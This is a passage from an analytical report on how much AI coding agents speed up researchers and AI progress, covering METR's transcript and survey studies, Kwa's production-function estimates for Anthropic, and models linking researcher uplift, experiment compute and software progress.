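Staff did some of the work only because AI made it quick. METR asked one staff member about eight pieces of finished code, and that person wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do the work by hand. The comparison with a generic "experienced engineer" also overstates the speedup, because staff specialise and would have been faster than that engineer at their own jobs. METR checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, but most of the misses were overestimates. When several staff members estimated their own speedups for a few days, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts.

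The estimate falls further when it covers the whole working day. The person with the lowest ratio, 2.1, used Claude Code for about 1.3 hours on a typical active day. If the rest of an eight-hour day went no faster, the uplift for the whole day was under 1.2. This bound could be too low, because somebody could in principle gain even more from AI outside coding, though METR doubts that its own staff did.

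METR illustrates this dilution with a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold speedup and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5. That figure is right for new tasks, because the four hours of coding are hours spent with AI. If the researcher instead spent four hours coding by hand and four in meetings before using AI, the same agent would cut that workday from eight hours to five, an uplift of 1.6. People who say that half their job is coding often don't specify whether they mean half their hours with AI or half their hours before they used it.

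Epoch AI also used AI models to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken without AI, and likewise treats the implied time saving as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

### Asking people about value

Value is hard to observe, so METR asked people about it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. One question was about speed. Three were about value, in the sense of what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

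- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them
- a question about the fraction of their work's value, which METR intended as the first question turned upside down

The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected a gap and was surprised that it wasn't larger. An academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI scores 3.9 on the speed measure (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), but may produce only slightly more value.

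METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. METR recruited respondents largely through GitHub, academic directories, its own networks and X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The months question and the fraction question should have given nearly the same answer, but they did not. METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

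METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the slowdown trial may have made them more realistic, or just more cautious. METR leans weakly towards the view that it made them more realistic.

The median of 1.3 for March 2025 roughly matches what the developers in the first trial believed about their speed, even though that trial measured a slowdown. The survey's respondents are a different group, and many may well have been doing work where the AI of early 2025 helped. But they may also have overestimated the effect, and nobody has run an experiment on them to find out. So the figure of 2 for March 2026 could be too high by a similar margin, or by a smaller one now that the tools are better.

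### The measure that research speed needs

Researcher uplift is uplift in value because it counts all of a researcher's useful output. Value here means how much the work contributes to better AI. METR's question about months measures nearly the same thing.

A company that wants to show its research has sped up will find it easier to report uplift on new tasks, because it already has its engineers' transcripts and staff asked about speed tend to think of their current work. METR guesses that this tendency inflates the answers in Anthropic's staff surveys. But a company could record a tenfold uplift on new tasks without getting its next model any sooner, simply by having its researchers commission many dashboards.

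Uplift on old tasks errs in the other direction because it leaves out experiments that used to be too laborious to attempt, some of which may be very valuable. For example, a researcher who can now test an idea on 20 datasets instead of 2 might catch a mistake that would have wasted a month of computing time, but uplift on old tasks would not include that saving.

For the engineer with the 80% agent, uplift on old and new tasks gives a usable range of 1.38 to 1.61, because the agent is only moderately fast and the engineer does the same two kinds of work as before. METR's studies don't combine into such a range because they cover different people doing different jobs. The second trial gives probable lower bounds of 1.04 and 1.22 for open-source developers, while the transcripts give soft upper bounds of 2.1 to 11.6 for seven people at METR. The survey's 1.4 to 2 is the only direct estimate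 of value among these results, and it relies on people's own judgement.

Even a reliable estimate of the value produced would cover only individual researchers. METR notes that it would miss research that AI systems do on their own and any gains from reorganising a company around those systems.

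## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

Much of a researcher's job isn't coding, so making researchers' coding 2.2 times faster won't make them 2.2 times as productive. The gain depends on how much of the job was coding before the speedup and on what researchers do with the time they save. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa applied economists' standard formulas for this kind of problem to Anthropic's code figures and concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled what a researcher there produces.

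### When the mix of work stays the same

Amdahl's law, which earlier put a ceiling on the speedup for a single task, applies to a whole job as well:

U = 1 / [(1 − b) + b/g]

Here b is the share of working time that was spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and U is the researcher uplift. The part in square brackets is the fraction of a week that the old week's work now takes.

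With the 80% agent, coding goes 2.2 times faster. If coding took up half the job, the uplift is about 1.4, the same as the engineer's uplift on old tasks, because both calculations keep the mix of work fixed. AI doesn't speed up the other half, so the uplift can't go above 2, even with an agent that writes code instantly.

Anthropic has run into this limit. As staff across the company pushed more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

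Amdahl's law gives the right answer only if there is no task substitution, meaning that researchers still do coding and other tasks in the same proportions as before. But researchers can now substitute coding for thinking. For example, instead of thinking for an afternoon about which of five settings to test, a researcher can have an agent write the code to test all five.

### When code can stand in for other work

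To allow for this, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into an amount of output. Let C be the code a researcher produces, E everything else the researcher does, and Y the resulting research output, each measured relative to its level before AI. The most common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = C^b × E^(1−b)

If b is one half, doubling the code alone raises output by 41%, and doubling both inputs doubles output. More code always raises output, but each further 41% gain takes twice as many extra lines as the one before.

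In this model, the best way to divide the week doesn't depend on how fast coding is. Faster coding is a reason to code more, since each hour yields more, and a reason to code less, since there is already plenty of code. The two cancel exactly. The researcher therefore goes on coding for half the week, produces g times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and gets an uplift of

U = g^b

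For the 80% agent this is the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5.

Cobb-Douglas has a fixed answer built in to the question of how well code makes up for other work. The constant-elasticity model, usually called CES, leaves the answer open:

Y = [b × C^ρ + (1 − b) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution. If an hour of coding becomes 1% more productive relative to an hour of other work, the researcher does best by raising the ratio of code to other work by σ%.

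When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements. Kwa compares them to left and right shoes, because more of one is little use without more of the other. Similarly, code for running an experiment is little use to a researcher who has no experiment worth running. When coding gets faster, researchers in this position spend less time on it and more on whatever is now scarce. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine, and faster coding leads researchers to spend more of the week coding.

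If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, the uplift is

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting the elasticity σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law, and letting it approach 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. For the 80% agent, the uplift is 1.4 at an elasticity of 0, 1.5 at 1, and 1.6 at 2, so the choice of model hardly matters. But if coding were 20 times faster, the uplift at those elasticities would be 1.9, 4.5 and 10.5. Kwa doesn't know the right elasticity for AI research, so an estimate that starts from a large coding speedup is close to useless.

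### Eight times as much code

Kwa started from code output instead. According to Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. Output began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, reaching 8 times its 2021–2024 level in the second quarter. Anthropic describes the figure as the typical engineer's output, but Kwa takes it to be an average over everyone who contributes code, which a few very prolific contributors could raise.

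Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work. He also assumes that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, code output rises exactly as much as coding speed, so an 8x coding speedup gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

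With other elasticities, code output and coding speed come apart, because people change how long they spend coding. Writing M for the increase in code output,

M = g × (time spent coding now) / (time spent coding before)

In the CES model, this is M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). Given a value of σ, this equation and the formula for U determine both the coding speedup and the uplift. If σ = 2, the uplift is (g + 1)/2, and setting g²/U equal to 8 gives g² = 4g + 4. The coding speedup is then 4.8 and the uplift is 2.9. Researchers spend 83% of their time coding, up from 50%, and working 4.8 times as fast for 1.66 times the hours produces 8 times the code.

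The first four columns of the table are Kwa's. The last column applies the CES formula to a case where coding *speed*, rather than code output, has risen 8-fold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup implied by 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Uplift if coding speed had risen 8-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
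| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

The uplift barely changes, even though the implied coding speedup ranges from 4 to 114. If code and other work are complements, researchers must be coding extremely fast to produce so much code in so little time, and they gain mainly from the hours this frees up. If code and other work are substitutes, researchers have moved into coding nearly full time, so a modest speedup can explain the extra code.

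Kwa also shows why the two cases come out so close. For elasticities near 1,

change in ln U ≈ b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The squared term appears because a given coding speedup is worth more when code can replace other work. The other term is subtracted because a higher elasticity means a smaller speedup accounts for the same output. The two terms cancel when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's 8 is close to that, so raising the elasticity by 1 changes the uplift by only about 2%.

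The uplift estimate is sensitive to b, the share of time spent coding before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is 2 if coding was a third of the job and 4 if it was two-thirds. Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. This guess matters far more than the elasticity in determining whether uplift at Anthropic is above or below 2.

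### Why start from output?

Code output depends on what researchers choose to do as well as how fast they can do it. If extra code weren't worth much, sensible researchers would spend the saved time on something else, and output would rise less than speed. Someone who knows only the coding speed has to guess how researchers would use that time. Coding speed is also hard to estimate, as the wide spread in METR's transcript study showed.

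Kwa slightly overstates the case when he writes that output is always the more robust starting point. By his own formula, that's true only once output has risen by a factor of more than e, or about 2.7. Suppose the engineer with the 80% agent merges 2.2 times as much code as before. As the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 2, the uplift calculated from that output falls from 1.6 to 1.4, while the uplift calculated from a coding speedup of 2.2 rises from 1.4 to 1.6, a slightly narrower range before rounding. At 8 times the code, though, output is clearly the more robust starting point.

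The 8-fold figure also sets a lower bound on the elasticity. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, a researcher with an infinitely fast agent could spend the whole week on that other work and do twice as much of it, which would require only twice as much code. An elasticity of 0.3 is barely possible, but it would mean that coding had become 114 times faster and that Anthropic's researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes up more than 17% of their time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5.

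### Easy code and hard code

AI probably speeds up some code much more than other code. An agent can write a plotting script almost instantly, but a change to the program that runs a company's largest training job needs careful checking. Kwa therefore built a second model that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. The speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, so if low-stakes coding becomes 27 times faster, high-stakes coding becomes 3 times faster. Kwa treats the two kinds as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

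If researchers split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI, 8 times the code implies that low-stakes coding became about 23 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. Much of the extra code is then low-stakes and less valuable. Low-stakes shares from 30% to 90% of coding time give uplifts from 2.66 to 2.33. Kwa rules out shares above 90% because code review and large experiments already took up too much of a researcher's time.

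This model is more sensitive to its elasticity, and values at the ends of that range can change the result by up to 17%. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, counting only coding agents.

### Longer code for the same job

All of this treats a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but agents tend to write longer programs than people do, with more comments and tests. METR's 2025 trial gives a rough measure of the difference. Ten of its developers completed some issues with AI and some without, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

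If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 8/1.83, or about 4.4-fold. The model with easy and hard code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Even in the Cobb-Douglas model, which gives higher estimates, a wordiness factor of 2 lowers the uplift to exactly 2.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of 2, because of when the increase happened. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code in that first quarter, and from what Kwa has heard, the newer models aren't much wordier than the ones before. So even if the entire first rise came from wordiness, code output has still grown 3.2-fold since, which gives an uplift of 1.8 under Cobb-Douglas. But this argument gets weaker as agents get faster, because researchers who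 no longer have time to read their code won't notice if it gets wordier.

One reader of Kwa's analysis guessed that AI needs 25% to 66% more lines of code for the same functionality, and 50% to 100% more counting superfluous tests and instruction files for the agents. Another reply gave a range of 1.25 to 2.5 times and suggested an experiment in which AI models take large samples of human and AI code and delete as many lines as they can without changing what the programs do. Anthropic could run this on its own code fairly cheaply.

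### Code that hardly matters

Some of the new code may do something new but contribute very little to research. At METR, people have had agents build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. These "Cadillac tasks" inflate uplift on new tasks.

The CES model already accounts for some of this, since each extra line adds less value than the last. Kwa would lower the estimate further only if people write even more marginal code than the model predicts. He also points out that this code must have some value if people spend their time sensibly. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so a job that would take 25 hours by hand still takes them at least an hour. It should therefore be worth at least an hour of ordinary coding, which is only 4% of the value of 25 hours of core work.

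How much of this code Anthropic's figure includes depends on what the company counts. In 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, but closer to 90% of all the code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. Redwood also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of very low-value code. A reader objected that developers at a good company are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so a lot of worthless merged code would mean that standards had collapsed.

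The 8-fold figure counts merged lines, which should exclude most throwaway scripts but may also exclude a lot of real research code, since researchers often never merge it. Merged code can also be valuable without helping research. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface that other programs use to reach its models, a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but it isn't obvious that they will make the next model arrive any sooner. One commenter suspected that most of Anthropic's new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing that code makes sense for the company, but an increase in it doesn't imply a similar increase in research output.

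Another commenter, who uses agents to build software, reported a bottleneck in ideas. Their team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often as it used to. This suggests that coding and good ideas are strong complements, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5 or more unless the team is also writing code it doesn't need.

### Coding because it's fun

Kwa's method infers from the amount of code researchers produce that the code is worth their time. But people also choose work because it is pleasant or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. Kwa readily believes that writing code has become more fun and that people do more of it for that reason.

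This can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose code and other work are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, and an agent makes coding 8 times faster. Researchers would do best to cut coding from half of their week to about a quarter, for an uplift of 2.2. If they enjoy working with the agent and keep coding for half the week, they produce 8 times the code and no more of anything else, and their uplift is 1.8. But an outsider who saw 8 times the code and knew the correct elasticity would assume the researchers had moved time out of coding, infer that they were coding 23 times faster, and calculate an uplift of 2.75.

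A commenter made this point more generally. Kwa assumes that people use their time well and infers that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. Someone who is sure that code is a poor substitute could infer from the same 8-fold increase that people are using their time badly. We can't tell from data on code output which of them is right. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, but the same commenter thought such a visible number would influence people anyway.

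Kwa expects this problem to grow as agents improve, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

### The other half of the job

Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up only coding, by contrast, lowers the estimate, because researchers also use AI to search the literature, analyse results and draft documents. If AI makes the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic also uses Claude to review proposed code changes before they merge, and found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

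The extra code can also slow the other half of the job, since someone has to review, maintain and understand it. If this cut researchers' non-coding output by a fifth, the estimate would drop to 2.53. Kwa considers only speedups outside coding, but Anthropic's trouble with code review is a reason to take slowdowns seriously too.

### Disagreement at METR

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush argues that in the early days of AI systems speeding up their own development, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully."

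Rush also gives the objections more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is about 1.6. Neither discount is extreme, and Kwa's central estimate for wordiness is higher than Rush's.

Rush is more worried than Kwa about who is counted in the average. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If salespeople have started merging small changes, they pull the average down. If occasional contributors have stopped contributing, the average goes up without anybody working faster. Kwa thinks this second effect is unlikely to be large. He notes that if the gains are concentrated in jobs unrelated to research, research has sped up less than the average suggests.

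Kwa's conclusion that the uplift is over 2 therefore depends not only on his robust result about elasticity, but also on the assumptions that coding was about half of the job and that most of the 8-fold increase is real. The mathematics doesn't support either assumption, and modest errors in both would take the uplift well below 2.

### From 8 to 45

TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that average daily code output per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, citing the amended share-offering document that the company filed on 2 November. Anthropic stresses that this measures the volume of code, not an equivalent gain in productivity.

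If the 45 counts the same thing as the 8, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. When Kwa extended the earlier trend, he expected a little over 10 by the end of June. On that reading of the 45, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would have jumped from 2.8 to 6.7. That could be right, since Cotra's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic for October was even higher, at maybe ten. But volume would also jump suddenly if engineers had stopped reading most of what their agents write, or had begun to let agents merge changes on their own.

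The lucky cancellation no longer holds either, because 45 is far from e². With an elasticity of 0.5, 45 times the code implies an uplift of 3.7, and with an elasticity of 2 it implies 12. Anthropic could narrow this range by recording what share of their time its researchers spend coding. If they use their time well, that share should be only 4% under the lower estimate and 96% under the higher one.

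## From more productive researchers to faster AI progress

Software progress depends on research labour and on experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes up chips that other experiments could use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

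### A rule of thumb

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, proposes a rule for combining the two inputs:

software speedup = U^0.55 × K^0.45

U is the researcher uplift and K is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that if everybody worked X times faster and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, like the one Kwa used for code and other work. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

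With compute unchanged, an uplift of 4 makes software progress about 2.15 times faster. Doubling the speed of software progress requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa used the rule to explain how his high estimate for Anthropic could be consistent with the company's April statement that AI had not come close to doubling its pace. His estimated uplift of 2.83 makes software progress only 1.77 times faster.

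Setting K to 1 makes sense when estimating AI's contribution, since the company would have bought most of the same chips anyway. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by this rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew 8-fold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, he calculates that research would go 5.1 times faster. But one of the two inputs to that calculation is growth in compute, and even before AI helped with research, companies needed more and more chips just to keep progress steady.

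K can also fall below 1, because agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents used a fifth of the chips otherwise available for experiments, an uplift of 1.5 would make software progress 1.13 times as fast, instead of 1.25 times.

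### Where the exponents come from

The split between 0.55 and 0.45 is Greenblatt's own judgement. Greenblatt also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling software progress takes an uplift of 2.7 if the exponent is 0.7, but an uplift of 10 if it is 0.3.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate the split. A company that spends well will shift money between researchers and compute until an extra dollar buys the same progress on either. In that case, as Cunningham and colleagues show, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading AI companies. Their central figure of two-thirds leaves labour with an exponent of one-third, so doubling the pace of AI progress would take an uplift of 8.

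A researcher on Google's Gemini models made a guess that points the same way. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the researcher as thinking that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", which implies a compute exponent of 0.7. However, that speedup could include the effect of larger training runs, in which case the guess overstates how much compute helps through experiments alone.

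Budgets probably understate the value of speeding researchers up. They show what a company will pay to hire one more person, but ten people get less done than one person working ten times faster, because the ten have to coordinate and sometimes duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt's U refers to working faster, so its exponent should be higher than labour's share of the budget, though nobody has measured how much higher.

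Better data would help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track how they divide research spending between people and compute, and the compute between uses. They consider both relatively easy to record. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A better but more expensive option is to randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets.

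### Adding training compute

Capabilities improve when companies find better algorithms and when they train on more chips. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up (on a logarithmic scale). If software supplied a share f of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, then

overall speedup = f × software speedup + (1 − f)

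Greenblatt puts f at about two-thirds, while Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes one half. Two-thirds looks somewhat high given the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and estimates of software progress include 3-fold and 10-fold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software's share is 42% with 3-fold software progress and 60% with 10-fold.

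The 80% agent gave a researcher an uplift of about 1.5. By Greenblatt's rule, that makes software progress 1.25 times as fast. The overall speedup is then 1.12 if software accounts for half of progress, and 1.17 if it accounts for two-thirds. Letting the labour exponent vary from 0.3 to 0.7 widens the range to 1.06 to 1.22.

| Researcher uplift | Software speedup, labour exponent 0.3 | Software speedup, 0.55 | Software speedup, 0.7 | Overall speedup at 0.55 |
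| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 (the 80% agent) | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.12–1.17 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest estimate for Anthropic) | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.39–1.51 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 2.64 | 1.57–1.76 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 5.01 | 2.27–2.70 |

Under this rule, doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3 if software supplies two-thirds of progress, and about 7.4 if it supplies half. Anthropic's estimate in April was far more cautious. Its staff had reported an uplift of about 4 in a survey, and it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, since the rule turns an uplift of 40 into an overall speedup of more than 5. For Anthropic's estimate to be right, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25. Greenblatt also raises the possibility that the survey's figure of 4 didn't measure uplift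 in this sense.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra ran the same chain in reverse, starting from the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. If AI caused the doubling by speeding up software progress, then software progress must have sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, because training compute also contributes to overall progress and didn't speed up. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

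This step fails if Anthropic was also scaling up its training runs faster than before. If software supplies two-thirds of progress and the contribution from training compute had grown 1.5 times faster, software progress would need to be only 2.25 times faster, not 2.5.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of one half. The labour uplift is then the square of the software speedup, which gives 4 to 9. Squaring also magnifies any error in the software speedup. For the same software speedups, Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 gives an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4, while 0.7 gives 2.7 to 4.8 and 0.3 gives 10 to 39. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had 1.5 times as much as the trend implied, Cotra's range would fall to between 2.7 and 6.

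Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. An uplift that doubles the pace at the start won't keep it doubled several months later. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. This agreement is weak support, because such self-reports have been badly wrong before, as METR's 2025 trial showed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

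### When ideas get harder to find

Economists describe this problem with a formula that Charles Jones introduced for technology in general. Write A for software efficiency and R for research effort, meaning labour and experiment compute combined:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth from a given amount of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

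The formula shows how quickly Cotra's required uplift grows. Suppose both exponents are 1, and efficiency and effort both tripled every year before AI helped, so the growth rate stayed constant. AI then doubles the growth rate. On the first day, this takes twice the usual effort. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times ahead of its old trend, so ideas are 1.7 times harder to find, and keeping the growth rate doubled takes 3.5 times the effort the company would have had without AI. If labour and compute have equal exponents and compute stays on its old trend, the required uplift is 4 on the first day, 12 after six months and 36 after a year.

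Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore consistent with AI having doubled the pace of software progress for about five months. If software progress were 2.5 times faster, the required uplift would pass 10 in less than two months. So if AI caused most of a whole year's acceleration, 10 is too low on these assumptions. Cotra avoids this problem by supposing, in line with METR's findings, that several causes may have contributed at first and that AI became the main cause later. Diminishing returns could also be milder than in this example.

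The ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, measures the returns to research effort. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. It matters most in a company where AI does all the research, because doubling software efficiency there doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If labour is the only input, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

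Estimates of r fall on both sides of that line. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure effort and got central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI, with 90% intervals that together run from 0.4 to 3.2. Their counts miss some relevant work. For example, a count of papers on language processing leaves out computer vision, although one of the standard components of language models came from that field. Effort and computing power also grew together, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger training runs, which would make these estimates of r too high.

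Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what these estimates would mean under full automation. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. For simplicity, they ignore any limits from compute or data.

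Tadepalli's model allows for partial automation. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and becomes cheaper to run fast enough. Cost is the more likely obstacle, with returns of 1.07 and an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

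### How much compute limits the gain

Including experiment compute can reverse these results. If labour grows with software efficiency but experiment compute stays fixed, labour's exponent in research effort multiplies λ. With the averages Chan, Winter and colleagues used, progress accelerates only if labour's exponent is above 1.01/1.40, or 0.72, which is slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range. At Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.5 times as long as the one before. Ho and Whitfill reach the same conclusion by dividing all their estimates of r by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

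Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that research needs both thought and data from experiments, and that neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. Experiment compute and software efficiency in AI have both grown 3- to 4-fold a year, faster than in other areas of software, which suggests that experiments matter. They also point out that better programming tools have automated much of the coding in research without dramatically accelerating research overall.

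If labour and compute are complements in this way, the speedup has a ceiling. Erdil and Barnett have no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In a CES model with equal weights, that elasticity limits the software speedup to about 5, however fast researchers become. The ceiling hardly matters at low levels of uplift. For example, an uplift of 1.5 gives a software speedup of 1.21, compared with 1.22 in the equivalent Cobb-Douglas model. But an uplift of 10 gives 2.4 instead of 3.2, and one of 100 gives 3.7 instead of 10. With this CES model, Cotra's backward calculation would give a required uplift of between 5 and 26.

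A figure for factories is weak evidence about AI research, and Erdil and Barnett admit that they can't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. Computing power has become far cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using so much more compute per employee that compute takes a growing share of spending, compute and labor are substitutes. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an elasticity of 2.58.

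Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Experiments on tiny models may show little about what works on the largest ones, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

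Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and their headcounts included staff who do no research. They also assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 makes the assumption look even worse.

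One reply to the compute argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that training runs and experiments could keep getting faster for this reason. But this doesn't help if useful experiments must scale up with the best models. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for every training run lets a company run twice as many experiments of the old size, but it also lets the company train a better model with the same chips. If experiments must scale up in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

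A stronger reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that people can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve those predictions. Faster researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully and look for improvements that need few experiments. This would let labour make up for some of the missing compute, but nobody knows how much. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments that randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover.

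Cobb-Douglas therefore seems a reasonable guide to uplifts of 1.5 or 3, where the models nearly agree. It is much less reliable for an uplift of 10, the case Cotra's argument depends on.

### Does the speedup feed itself?

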